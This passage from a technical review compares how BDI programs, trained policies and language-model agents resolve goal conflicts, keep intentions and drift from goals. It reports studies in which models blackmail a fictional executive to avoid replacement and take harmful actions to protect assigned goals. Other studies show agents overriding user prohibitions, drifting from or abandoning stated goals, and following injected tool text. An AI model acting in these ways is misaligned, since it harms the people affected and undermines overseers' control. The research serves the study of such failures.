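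The agents could not see the tests, so they had no reliable equivalent of HACKER's record of goals to protect. Models asked to judge from the code whether a finished implementation was correct were right only 53 percent of the time. When the researchers told the agents each time a request failed verification and allowed one repair, the average share of chains completed rose from 51 to 59 percent.

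## Resolving conflicts between goals

After an agent detects a conflict between goals, it still has to resolve it. Suppose the delivery robot can carry its parcel straight to the desk in 10 steps, but would arrive with 10 percent charge and break the battery rule. Stopping at the charger on the way takes 16 steps and leaves it with 60 percent, while a shorter stop takes 14 steps and leaves it with 30 percent.

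Three common rules for such cases are a weighted sum, a limit with a learned penalty, and a strict order of priority. Their choices depend on the details:

| Rule | Route |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum of steps and charge | Direct if charge has a weight below 0.107, full charge if it has more |
| Learned penalty, average final charge of at least 20 percent | Direct four times in five, full charge once in five |
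| Learned penalty, final charge above 20 percent in 99 percent of deliveries | Brief stop in 99 percent of deliveries |
| Strict priority, delivery time first | Direct |
| Strict priority, battery first | Full charge |
| Strict priority, battery first but only up to the limit | Brief stop |

### Weighted sums

Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, use weights that add up to 1 and have the agent pick the action with the highest weighted sum of learned values:

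score(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + w₂Q₂(s, a) + …

Let w be the weight on the final charge, measured in percent, and 1 − w the weight on minus the number of steps. The direct route scores −10(1 − w) + 10w and the full charge scores −16(1 − w) + 60w. The two are equal when 6(1 − w) = 50w, so the choice flips at w = 6/56, or about 0.107. This threshold means little by itself because it depends on the units of charge. If the designer wrote the charge as 0.1 and 0.6 instead of 10 and 60, the choice would flip at about 0.923.

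The weight sets an exchange rate between steps and charge, but it does not enforce a limit. At w = 0.15, the robot will walk up to 8 extra steps to gain 50 points of charge. If a closed corridor makes the detour 10 steps long, the robot goes straight to the desk and breaks the rule. The designer can raise the weight, but the robot will still skip charging if the detour is long enough. A high weight also makes the robot charge unnecessarily. At w = 0.5, it would walk 6 extra steps to go from 80 to 90 percent.

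Weighted sums also can't select some sensible compromises. The brief stop is Pareto optimal, which means no other route is better on one objective without being worse on the other. But it outscores the direct route only if w is above 0.167 and the full charge only if w is below 0.063, so no weight makes it the top-scoring route. On a graph of steps against charge, the brief stop lies below the straight line between the other two routes, which passes through 43 percent at 14 steps.

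One solution is to let the robot choose at random. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that if policies can be random, weighted sums can find every policy that no other policy beats on all objectives. In the example, a robot that takes the full charge two times in three averages 14 steps and 43 percent charge at the end, which beats the brief stop. But it still arrives with 10 percent charge one time in three, so this solution works only if the owner cares about averages.

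Another reply is to change the formula. Chebyshev scalarisation compares each objective with the best value found for it, z, and picks the action with the smallest worst shortfall:

score(s, a) = max over objectives i of wᵢ|Qᵢ(s, a) − zᵢ|

In practice, z also includes a small constant, left out here. With weights of 0.88 on steps and 0.12 on charge, the brief stop wins:

| Route | Weighted shortfall in steps | Weighted shortfall in charge | Larger of the two |
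|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Brief stop | 3.52 | 3.60 | 3.60 |
| Full charge | 5.28 | 0 | 5.28 |

This formula is harder to learn with because the worst shortfall over a whole run is not the sum of the worst shortfalls in its parts, so the usual step-by-step learning rule loses its guarantee. *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (2024) describes this problem for non-linear formulas in general. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that several such formulas failed in practice, although in theory they could reach the missing compromises. In *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a smoothed Chebyshev formula performed better than weighted sums but still had trouble when the set of best compromises had gaps.

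Shah and Jeewa tested both formulas in small game worlds, including one in which a submarine has to travel further for more valuable treasure. With either formula, the agent often lost good solutions it had found earlier in training. The researchers favour methods such as Pareto Q-learning, which learns many compromises in one run and leaves the choice among them until later. Pareto Q-learning stores its values in a table, so it needs too much memory for large environments.

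### A limit with a learned penalty

If the owner has a limit in mind, training can use it directly. The policy should be as fast as possible while keeping the charge J_charge at or above a limit k. A common method trains a penalty λ along with the policy's weights θ. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use a version of it, which in simplified form is

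L(θ, λ) = J_speed(θ) + λ(J_charge(θ) − k)

λ ← max(0, λ + η(k − J_charge(θ)))

The policy learns to maximize L, while λ rises when the charge is below the limit and falls when the charge is above it. The constant η sets how fast λ changes.

Suppose that k is 20, η is 0.001 and λ starts at 0. At first the direct route is best, but it falls short of the limit by 10 points, so λ rises by 0.01 per round of training. Once λ passes 0.12, the full-charge route becomes best. It exceeds the limit by 40 points, so λ falls by 0.04 and the direct route is best again for the next four rounds. This cycle repeats, so the robot takes the full-charge route once every five rounds.

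The average charge is then exactly 20 percent, so the constraint holds, but four deliveries in five break the battery rule. More training would not help, because mixing the two routes at these rates is the correct solution to the problem as stated. The designer has to constrain something else, such as the share of deliveries that end at or below 20 percent. If that share is capped at 1 percent, the brief stop becomes the best route for the other 99 percent. Skalse and colleagues also mention methods that limit the worst outcomes instead of the average.

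A limit must also be attainable. If the charger is broken and every route ends at 15 percent or less, λ keeps rising and the penalty eventually outweighs the delivery goal. Skalse and colleagues point out that using constrained methods requires knowing in advance what level of safety is possible.

### A strict order of priority

A strict order needs no such knowledge. The agent first keeps the actions that are best for the top goal, or within a small tolerance τ of the best:

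A₁ = {a : Q₁(s, a) ≥ max Q₁(s, a′) − τ}

The agent then picks the action in A₁ with the highest Q₂, and continues in the same way for any further goals. If the charger were broken, a robot whose first goal is to keep its battery charged would save as much charge as it could.

A strict order can sacrifice any amount of a lower goal for a tiny gain in a higher one. A robot that ranks battery charge above speed would choose a 100-step route that ends at 61 percent charge over a 16-step route that ends at 60. With a tolerance τ of 5 points, the robot would treat the two charges as equal and take the shorter route. But the tolerance applies to every decision, so small losses can add up. Skalse and colleagues proved that the total loss on the top goal is at most τ/(1 − γ) in the long run, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.99, that limit is 500 points, which is no guarantee for a battery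 that holds 100. They also proved that the method follows the strict order exactly if τ is smaller than every gap between action values, but a designer usually cannot know those gaps beforehand.

A threshold can also make a strict priority order less rigid. If charge above the limit earns nothing extra, the brief stop and the full charge are equally good for the battery, so the robot picks the faster one and finds the compromise that weighted sums miss. But thresholds, like the Chebyshev formula, make learning harder because reward no longer adds up step by step. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, note that earlier methods of this kind lacked guarantees and sometimes never reached the goal state. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning Under Stochastic State Transitions* (2020) gives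 an example with random outcomes in which a threshold rule chose a policy even though another was at least as good on both objectives and better on one.

Skalse and colleagues also combine priorities with learned penalties. Their second method trains for the top goal first, then uses the level it reached as a limit while training for the next goal. The limit is attainable because training has already reached it. But the guarantee covers only the final policy, so the robot may still run its battery down during training.

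### Avoiding a conflict by changing the order of steps

All these rules decide which goal loses. In many cases neither has to, because the conflict comes only from the order of the steps. Yao and Logan (2016), in *Action-Level Intention Selection for BDI Agents*, give the example of a Mars rover with two plans:

- To study a rock, it collects a sample and then analyses it. It must be in position to collect the sample, and the analysis overwrites its data buffer.
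- To send an image, it compresses the image and then transmits it. The image must be in the buffer for compression, and the rover has to turn out of position to transmit.

If the rover finishes the rock plan first, the analysis destroys the image. If it finishes the image plan first, it turns away from the rock. Only these two of the six possible orders fail. In the other four, the rover collects the sample and compresses the image before doing anything else.

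A large set of plans has far too many orders to check them all. Yao, Logan and Thangarajah (2014), in *SP-MCTS-based Intention Scheduling for BDI Agents*, use Monte Carlo tree search, which samples orders at random and concentrates on the promising ones. The scheduler starts with a goal-plan tree for each goal and a marker for how far the agent has got in each. It then repeats four phases:

1. Selection. Starting from the present situation, it follows branches that have given good results or that it has rarely tried, until it reaches the edge of the search tree.
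2. Expansion. It adds a new branch for each step that the agent could take next in any of its plans, and picks one of them at random.
3. Simulation. From there it plays out random steps until the agent has achieved every goal or cannot continue. It does this several times and keeps the highest number of goals achieved.
4. Update. It passes this number back to the earlier branches.

When its time runs out, the scheduler returns the first step of the best branch. Using the best simulation rather than the average makes sense when nothing happens by chance, because the agent can repeat the steps that worked.

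The 2014 version treated each plan as a single block. It achieved all 20 goals in each of 50 trials, but so did the older method of summarizing and guarding the conditions that goals need. Yao and Logan then let the scheduler switch between goals after any action. They compared this scheduler with three other methods on randomly generated sets of 10 goals and on a simulated lift with 10 passenger requests. The table shows the average number of goals achieved.

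| Test | One goal at a time | Taking turns | Guarded conditions | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A third of plans depend on earlier steps | 10 | 3.04 | 10 | 10 |
| All plans below the top goal depend on earlier steps | 10 | 2.82 | 9.72 | 10 |
| Same, with one plan for about 75% of goals | 7.36 | 2.12 | 8.52 | 10 |
| Same, with five actions per plan instead of three | 6.52 | 1.32 | 8.30 | 10 |
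| Lift | 10 | 1.10 | 10 | 10 |

By default, Jason takes one step toward each goal in turn, and this did very badly. It is a weak baseline, since simply finishing one goal before starting the next worked perfectly in three of the five tests. However, that method makes some goals wait a long time. In the first test, the standard deviation of its completion times was about 43 cycles of the agent's loop, compared with 4 for the tree search.

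In the second row's setting, the tree search still achieved 9.08 goals when about two facts in the environment changed at random in every cycle, while taking turns achieved 1. But a rule that favoured the goals most at risk from changes achieved nearly as many as the search, 8.56. The search took 35 milliseconds to order 150 actions. Like the guarding method, it relies on accurate lists of conditions and effects.

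Later work has reduced the computation needed for the search and widened the range of goals. *Intention Progression using Quantitative Summary Information* (Yao, Alechina and colleagues, 2021) reduced the number of simulations by computing summaries of the goal-plan trees in advance. *Intention Progression with Temporally Extended Goals* (Yao, Alechina and Logan, 2024) replaced the trees with reward machines, which let the agent also pursue goals such as never letting its battery run out. A plan in this system can be a hand-written procedure or a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

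The 2024 scheduler was tested on a simulated rover that had to do experiments at several sites, avoid holes, recharge once and return to base. Running out of charge or entering a hole carried an infinite penalty, so avoiding both took strict priority over any other reward. The rover completed every experiment when it had 11 or fewer, and an average of 14.5 out of 15 in the hardest setting, where completing all of them may have been impossible. The plans did not account for the holes, so the scheduler had to reject any that led into one. The paper does not compare these results with those of another scheduler, and it assumes that every action has a predictable effect.

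Agents can also postpone a goal without searching through possible orderings. *Reliable Intention Selection in BDI Agents with Recovery Shields* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2025) adds a monitor that suspends an intention that would break a formal rule and resumes it once that is safe. The monitor also responds to changes that other agents cause.

If the parcel is due in 12 steps and the robot needs 14 to keep its battery above the limit, no schedule can meet both goals, and the agent has to give up one. Agiollo and Omicini found little research on using machine learning to choose which desires to commit to, compared with the work on learning plans.

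### When a model's memory and instructions disagree

Language-model agents often receive conflicting instructions with no rule for choosing between them. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (Pandey, 2026) tests conflicts between a memory of the user's past requests and preferences and a "skill", a file in which a developer describes how to do a task. Many agents now use both. In one scenario, the memory records that the user's software always goes to an old server, the skill allows only the new one, and the user asks the agent to start the deployment. The agent's tool call shows which source it followed.

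The 52 scenarios were divided equally among conflicts about facts, answer format, procedures and permissions. Pandey ran three versions of each scenario three times with each of three open-weight models, which gave 1,383 usable runs. In the basic version, the memory came last, just before the task. The second version put the skill last, and the third kept the basic order but added a rule that the skill takes absolute precedence. The table shows how often the models followed the skill over the memory, in percent.

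| Conflict | Llama 3.1 8B | With rule | Llama 3.3 70B | With rule | GPT-OSS-20B | With rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 52 | 41 | 81 | 87 | 88 | 100 |
| Format | 39 | 65 | 32 | 83 | 87 | 97 |
| Procedures | 48 | 36 | 84 | 92 | 94 | 100 |
| Permissions | 77 | 92 | 97 | 97 | 28 | 90 |

Without the rule, the lowest and highest figures, 28 and 97 percent, both come from permission conflicts, where the user's memory forbids an action that the skill requires, such as changing a database without approval. GPT-OSS-20B usually did not take the action, while the larger Llama model almost always did.

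The order of the two sources also mattered. In conflicts over facts or procedures, moving the skill next to the task made models follow the skill more often in all six combinations of model and conflict type, by 6 to 28 percentage points. Most of these shifts are too small to be conclusive individually, but six shifts in the same direction are unlikely to have occurred by chance. In format conflicts, the same move made both Llama models follow the skill less often. Pandey has no explanation for this reversal.

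The models rarely explained their choices. When they resolved a conflict by calling a tool, 98.8 percent of the calls came with no text. A simple phrase search found no mention of the conflict in 89 percent of all runs, including those with text, though it may have missed some mentions. The test covered only a single response, so it does not show whether an agent would have mentioned the conflict after finishing the task.

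### Harming others to protect an assigned goal

Some conflicts arise when a harmful action would serve a model's goal. In earlier safety tests, models blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) studied what such choices depend on. They paired 14 goals with 18 harmful actions to create 252 conflicts. In each, the model could either take the harmful action and keep its goal or refuse and lose it. All the results come from one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

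The researchers first asked the model to compare the goals in pairs, and then the harms. From these answers they gave each goal an importance G and each harm a severity H. They then gave the model each conflict as a choice between two letters, and measured how strongly it leaned towards the harmful one. This lean, D, is the logarithm of the odds, so 0 means an even chance and 2 means 88 percent. They fitted the formula

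D ≈ α + β_G G − β_H H

The formula explained 56 percent of the variation in D on conflicts left out of the fitting, compared with 23 percent for importance alone and 30 percent for severity alone. Letting the effect of a goal depend on the harm hardly improved the fit. The model's choices look more like a weighted sum than a strict ban on harm, because a more important goal made it more likely to do harm of any severity. But the formula leaves a lot of the variation unexplained, and much of that is specific to individual goals and harms.

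The letter also predicted what the model did next. The researchers inserted one of the two letters as the model's answer and told the model to act by calling a tool. It took the harmful action 98 percent of the time after the letter for the harmful option and 3 percent after the other letter. In more than half of the 252 conflicts, the model almost always chose the harmful option in this bare format.

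Presentation changed the results greatly. The researchers wrote 94 of the conflicts as fictional scenarios and varied how the model had to respond and how much it had to work out:

| Presentation | Harmful choices |
|---|---|
| All facts given, answer with one letter | 37.5% |
| All facts given, describe the next action | 47.8% |
| All facts given, call a tool | 73.8% |
| Mailbox, relevant emails open, harmful option pointed out | 45.3% |
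| Mailbox, relevant emails open, harmful option not pointed out | 25.4% |
| Mailbox, emails not open | 2.8% |

Adding a fictional story made the model more likely to refuse, but the conflicts that were riskiest without the story were mostly still the riskiest with it. Asking for a tool call made the model less likely to refuse.

The 2.8 percent harm rate in the last row is weak evidence that the model became safer when it had to investigate, because in 84 percent of those runs it neither did the harm nor refused to. In the runs where it did one or the other, it chose harm about one time in six. A more capable agent that found the relevant emails more often could have a higher harm rate even if its preferences were the same.

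### Trained instruction priority

Developers can train a model to follow a general order of priority. In the instruction hierarchy that Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024, the developer's instructions outrank the user's, which outrank text returned by tools. Training uses examples in which these sources conflict and reinforces answers that follow the higher-ranking source. If a web page contains an instruction for the delivery robot to leave its parcel in the lobby, a model trained this way should ignore it.

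This works well when there are only a few levels. According to Pandey, leading models score above 99 percent on standard tests with two levels. They do much worse on ManyIH-Bench, a 2026 test with 853 tasks and up to 12 levels. The best of ten models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 42.7 percent right, and GPT-5.4 got 39.5 percent. Accuracy fell as the number of levels rose, and it fell by about eight points when the test expressed the same order with numerical scores instead of ranks. Newer models may do better, but a model that had fully learned the principle would do equally well however the order was written.

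The hierarchy also does not settle conflicts between instructions of equal rank. Memories and skills often arrive in the same part of the model's input, with no indication of which is more important. Pandey added a rule that ranked them, and the two larger models followed that ranking more often, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama model still violated it in 17 percent of format conflicts. The smallest model complied less often on facts and procedures with the rule than without it, though the difference could be due to chance.

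The rule also had a serious side effect, although it did not mention safety or permissions. GPT-OSS-20B had mostly refused to take actions that the user's memory prohibited, but with the rule in place it took them 90 percent of the time. It also paused less often to ask the user.

### Rules that people can edit and tendencies they can only measure

A strict priority order in a program would have had the same side effect, because it would also have put the skill above the user's prohibitions. But an engineer could have seen this by reading the order and added an exception for prohibited actions, which the program would then apply every time. In a language model, the exception would be one more instruction whose effect has to be measured.

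The formula that Jaipersaud and Creager fitted, with one weight for importance and another for severity, only describes the model's choices, so changing a weight in the formula would not change the model. The same is true of the formula that predicts when the maze network goes for the cheese instead of the corner. In the Sokoban network, researchers found the connections through which competing paths suppress each other, but they still had to intervene and observe the results to learn what those connections do.

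Some trained policies fall between the two because they take the weights of their objectives as an input. The robot's owner could increase the weight on charge without retraining, but would still have to check how the robot behaves, because in *GraphAllocBench* such policies sometimes settled on poor solutions and did not respond to the weights as they should.

Designers can also keep the most important rules outside the model. Pandey suggests a program that compares memories and skills before the model receives them and asks the user about any contradiction. The delivery robot's software could likewise estimate the final charge for each route and block any that ends at or below 20 percent. The block would work whichever route the model chose, as long as the estimates were right. Rules that a program cannot easily check, such as an instruction not to disturb busy people, are much harder to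 enforce this way.

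## Intentions in BDI agents compared with learned policies

A rule for settling conflicts is of little use if the agent reconsiders each conflict at every step. BDI programs prevent this with intentions. Unlike desires, intentions persist, rule out conflicting options and prompt further planning. Once the delivery robot intends to make a delivery, it no longer weighs the delivery against a patrol at every corner.

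### How long to keep an intention

Rao and Georgeff distinguished three levels of commitment, which differ in what can end an intention:

| Commitment | The robot keeps the intention until | The parcel burns | The owner cancels the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | It believes the parcel is on the desk | Keeps trying | Keeps trying |
| Single-minded | It believes the parcel is on the desk or can never get there | Stops | Keeps trying |
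| Open-minded | Either of these holds, or it no longer has the goal | Stops | Stops |

The failure condition f in Goal(s, P, f) lets a programmer write single-minded commitment into one particular goal.

After an agent adopts a goal, the goal can be active or suspended until the agent drops it. Suppose the robot adopts the goal of delivering a parcel. The goal becomes active when the program starts choosing steps from the delivery plan. If the battery then runs low, the program suspends the delivery and activates the goal of recharging. The unfinished plan stays in memory, and the robot should still refuse an order to take the parcel elsewhere. When the delivery becomes active again, the program has to check whether the plan will still work, because somebody may have locked the storeroom. The program drops the delivery goal once the parcel is on the desk, or earlier if its level of commitment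 allows.

### Turning policies into intentions and back

A policy gives an action for every state, while an intention has a single target state and its plan usually covers only one route there. Simari and Parsons (2006), in *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture*, showed how to convert between the two. They call the state the agent has committed to reaching an "intention", and the sequence of actions that should take it there an "i-plan". An i-plan obeys a policy if it has the same action as the policy for every state along the route.

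Suppose the building has only five places. The dock, junction, hall and desk lie in a row from west to east, and the lobby is a dead end north of the junction. The robot is holding the parcel, earns a reward of 1 for reaching the desk, and has a discount factor of 0.9.

| Place | Best value | Best action | Number from the i-plan | After filling the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | 0.73 | East | 1 | 1 |
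| Junction | 0.81 | East | 2 | 2 |
| Hall | 0.90 | East | 3 | 3 |
| Desk | 1.00 | Stop | 4 | 4 |
| Lobby | 0.73 | South | 0 | 1.8 |

The intention extracted from the policy is the state the robot reaches by following the policy from its current position until the value stops rising, assuming that every action has its most likely outcome. From the dock, the values rise from 0.73 to 1.00 and the path ends at the desk, so the desk is the intention and the i-plan is "east, east, east". From the lobby, the intention is the same but the i-plan is "south, east, east". This procedure works for any policy, good or bad.

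To go the other way, suppose the robot has only the i-plan that starts at the dock. Simari and Parsons give its actions increasing values:

val(i-th action) = i × U

U is the plan's utility, here 1, and every action outside the plan gets 0. In the worked example, the goal receives the next number, so the desk gets 4. The robot follows the plan by moving to higher numbers, but it has no instructions if somebody pushes it into the lobby. Value iteration, a standard algorithm that updates each state's value from those of its neighbours, can supply them. If the plan's numbers stay fixed, the lobby gets 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and the action "south". The result is again the optimal policy. In a larger building, an agent that stopped the algorithm early might return to its old route when a better one was available.

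Simari and Parsons proved that a BDI agent's i-plans obey the optimal policy under strict assumptions. The agent must choose the best intention and the best i-plan, and it must break ties in the same order as the policy. If somebody opened a door between the lobby and the desk, there would be two equally short routes from the junction. The policy might then go through the hall while the BDI agent went through the lobby, and the i-plan would not obey the policy even though both were optimal.

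The more demanding assumption is that the agent chooses the best intention. Suppose that leaving the parcel in the lobby also ended the delivery and earned 0.95. From the dock, the lobby would be worth 0.95 × 0.81, or 0.77, compared with 0.73 for the desk. A BDI agent that picked its goal by reward before planning a route would choose the desk. Simari and Parsons say that this order of reasoning is why BDI agents struggle to behave optimally.

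A policy made from i-plans also fits only the agent's current intentions. Capturing everything a BDI agent might do would require running its deliberation in every state that no earlier plan covered. This would take at least as much computation as finding the optimal policy directly, so Simari and Parsons present the full mapping as a theoretical result.

### Bold and cautious agents in a changing world

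Tileworld, which Pollack and Ringuette described in *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990), is a simulated grid for testing how agents should divide their time between thinking and acting. In a simplified version, holes appear and disappear at random, and the agent scores by reaching a hole before it disappears.

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, compared bold agents, which finish a plan before reconsidering it, with cautious agents, which reconsider much more often. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, and cautious agents when it changed fast. Suppose an agent is heading for a hole 12 steps away, and replanning takes as long as 2 steps. If it replans after every step, it spends about 24 steps' worth of time replanning, which is wasted if nothing has changed. But if the hole vanishes after 3 steps, a bold agent walks the other 9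 unnecessarily.

Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* repeated the experiment in a richer Tileworld, with 14 levels of commitment and 11 rates of change. Each combination had 51 trials of 80,000 time steps. The table compares the most and least committed agents. The t-value is the difference between their average scores divided by the estimated random error in that difference, and a value above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance.

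| Rate of change | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t-value | 1.1 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 7.0 | 3.2 | 0.7 |

The most committed agent had the higher average at every rate of change, and its advantage was largest at moderate rates. The advantage was smaller in a slow world, where there are few new options and plenty of time to consider them, and in a fast one, where saving time matters more but so do missed opportunities.

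Unlike Kinny and Georgeff, Pollack found no speed at which the least committed agent did better. One likely reason is that her agents filtered out only options that conflicted with their plans, and an important enough option could override the filter. A bold agent that ignores everything until it has finished could not make such exceptions.

In 2004, Simari and Parsons, in *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, compared BDI agents with Markov decision process (MDP) solutions in the simplified Tileworld. On an n by n grid, the agent can be on any square, and each square may or may not contain a hole, so the number of states is

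n² × 2^(n²)

The number of states is 4,608 for a 3 by 3 grid, about a million for 4 by 4, 839 million for 5 by 5 and roughly 10³² for 10 by 10. The researchers could compute exact policies only for grids of about 4 by 4. For larger grids they used approximations, such as a policy that takes only the nearest holes into account.

On a 7 by 7 grid, the best approximation considered three holes, which cut the number of states from about 10¹⁶ to under a million. It outscored the BDI agent even when replanning took the BDI agent no time. On a 20 by 20 grid, the BDI agent could still see every hole, while one of the MDP agents saw only three squares in each direction. The BDI agent scored far higher when holes changed slowly and never scored lower.

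The 2006 paper cites these experiments as evidence that MDP agents outperform BDI agents wherever an exact solution is feasible, but the experiments never compared an exact solution with a BDI agent. The results show that an approximation can lose its advantage when it leaves out too much of the world. They are weaker evidence about neural networks, which do not need a separate entry for every state. The Sokoban network, for example, handles boards with far more possible arrangements than anyone could list.

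### Whether trained policies have intentions

An optimal policy gives the best action for every state, so an agent following it can choose again at each step without losing reward and needs no commitment. The agent can still look committed. Suppose a robot is 10 steps from each of two equally good desks and steps east. The eastern desk is now 9 steps away and the western one 11, so with a discount factor of 0.99 their values are 0.914 and 0.895, and the robot keeps going east.

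If somebody then carried the robot two steps west, it would head for the western desk, whereas a robot that intended to reach the eastern desk would turn back towards it. This suggests testing for intentions by putting an agent in the same state after different earlier choices and checking whether those choices still affect its behaviour. A policy that receives only the current state cannot pass this test unless the designer includes the earlier choice in the state.

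A network with memory can have something like an intention. The Sokoban network carries planned paths from one step to the next, and the strongest path suppresses the alternatives, much as an intention rules out other options. But a BDI program has a written rule for when to drop an intention, and researchers still cannot fully explain when the Sokoban network switches from one box to another.

Trained policies can benefit from committing to a subgoal because their value estimates contain errors and their decisions take time. An error of 0.02 is enough to reverse the ranking of the two desks, so a robot that decides again at every step might keep turning around. Options and two-level policies reduce this problem by keeping the same subgoal for several steps.

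### Goal drift in language-model agents

A language-model agent also makes a new choice at every step, but it usually sees a transcript of what it has done so far. Researchers call an agent's gradual departure from the goal in its instructions "goal drift."

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four models from 2024 in charge of a simulated stock portfolio. The instructions set one goal, such as maximizing profit, while later emails and news articles favoured another, such as cutting emissions. The drift score ranged from 0 (no more drift than in a run without this pressure) to 1 (the most drift possible).

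When the instructions simply stated the profit goal, final scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. When the goal was to cut emissions, they ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Drift nearly disappeared when the instructions told the agent to spend its whole budget on the assigned goal and completely ignore the other.

Switching between goals was harder, even with the blunter instructions. The agents first pursued profit as a temporary step for up to 64 simulated quarters, then had to return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares after the switch, but it sometimes failed to sell a few old ones. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Across the models, failing to sell old shares was a bigger problem than buying the wrong new ones.

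To look for the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with filler text of the same length, which usually produced much less drift. They then used a transcript in which the agent had answered every message with a meaningless sentence. Drift increased with the number of these answers, which suggests the models were imitating their own earlier behaviour. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

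Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading test with newer models. All the models from 2025 showed practically no drift over 30 steps. The researchers then had them take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recognized the right goal but had trouble carrying it out. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently. In a second simulation, where agents set the order of patients in an emergency room, most models recovered well.

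In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers changed the goal in its original instructions to cutting emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, while the reasoning version of Sonnet usually switched. The problem here was too much persistence. Both kinds of failure would make sense if the models were more committed to the behaviour in the transcript than to the stated goal. An open-minded BDI agent would check whether profit was still its goal.

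Whether an agent keeps a goal can also depend on what the goal is. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that coding agents dropped instructions that went against security or privacy more readily than instructions that supported these values. The agents tended to violate instructions more over time, and comments in the code could trigger violations. The tests covered three models and three pairs of values.

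### Restated goals and written plans

Repeating the goal seems to help, at least with small models. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, had three open models play customers of a shop or an airline. They measured drift D by how far each model's word predictions differed from those of GPT-4.1. To estimate where drift would settle, they fitted a straight line to its change from one turn to the next:

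change in D ≈ a + bD

The change is zero at D = −a/b. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this value of D fell from 20.4 to 17.6 when the researchers restated the goal at turns 4 and 7. A judge model also rated the responses as better aligned with the customer's goal.

Dongre and colleagues conclude from the negative b that drift levels off instead of growing without limit. But random fluctuations alone can make b negative even when drift is slowly rising, and the conversations were too short to rule out a slow rise. The evidence that reminders reduce drift is stronger than the evidence that drift stops growing.

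A written plan can help with longer tasks. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) analysed 21,120 runs in which coding agents tried to fix software bugs. The standard plan told them to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. Agents succeeded less often without this plan. Repeating it every five steps reduced plan violations and improved success rates.

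The researchers scored compliance as the cube root of the product of three fractions: the share of the plan's phases the agent carried out, the share it carried out in the right order, and the share of its activity that belonged to the plan. An agent that only found the code and patched it would score (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.63. Average compliance was 13 percent lower on a harder set of bugs.

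A poor plan reduced success more than having no plan. Adding sensible steps early on, such as running the project's existing tests, could also lower success if they did not fit the way the model normally worked. The plan was only advice, so the model could skip a phase at any time.

### Strengths and weaknesses of each design

| | BDI program | Trained policy | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
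| Inspection | An engineer can list its intentions and the rules for dropping them | Researchers need probes and interventions | People can read its instructions and plans, but it may not follow them |
| Changing a goal | Edit an entry | Change the goal input if there is one, or retrain | Edit the instructions and check that the old transcript does not outweigh them |
| Unforeseen situations | No plan may apply | Always produces an action, which may be a bad one | Can improvise a plan, which may be a bad one |
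| Authoring effort | Programmers write the plans and their conditions | Engineers supply data or a simulator, usually with a reward, and pay for training | Users write instructions, but developers have already paid for training |
| Performance | Limited by the plan library | Can be excellent on tasks like those in training | Covers many tasks, with reliability that varies by model |

The performance row is the least certain, because few experiments run these designs on the same task. The Tileworld experiments do, but their BDI agents only had to plan a route to a single hole, which is easy to program. The results would differ for folding laundry, where nobody can write down every movement, or for a safety procedure that staff have to follow exactly.

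### Hybrid agents

Hybrid designs put learned components inside a BDI structure. Agiollo and Omicini surveyed 98 papers that use machine learning in BDI agents or in agents with a similar structure. Many of the papers do not mention BDI, and some count towards several parts:

| Part of the agent | Papers that use machine learning for it |
|---|---|
| Sensing | 8 |
| Revising beliefs | 7 |
| Representing beliefs | 46 |
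| Representing desires | 15 |
| Generating options | 0 |
| Representing intentions | 17 |
| Filtering desires into intentions | 3 |
| Planning | 62 |

The survey's text gives six papers on desires, but its table lists 15. Either way, most of the work concerns beliefs and plans. Language models appear in 50 of the 98 papers. Of the 62 planning papers, 51 involve generating new plans, whereas older work more often involved learning which plan to choose from a library.

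A hybrid can also let a language model choose the goals while ordinary code enforces commitment to them. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) describes such an agent, built for ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. The language model proposes goals, hypotheses and experiments. A program records predictions before the agent acts and accepts a hypothesis only if its predictions match what happens. The program also compiles accepted goals into a plan, which it shows to the model when the model chooses actions.

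The agent abandoned its plan on 0 percent of the steps that Arjmandi scored with this store of commitments, and on 100 percent without it. This is weak evidence because the comparison used one game with three runs per version, and one of the runs without the store had no plan to score. Arjmandi scored the other two against the plan that the full system would have made, which the agent never saw and could hardly have followed. The agent completed no levels in any of the 52 runs of the wider study, so the store's effect on success remains unknown.

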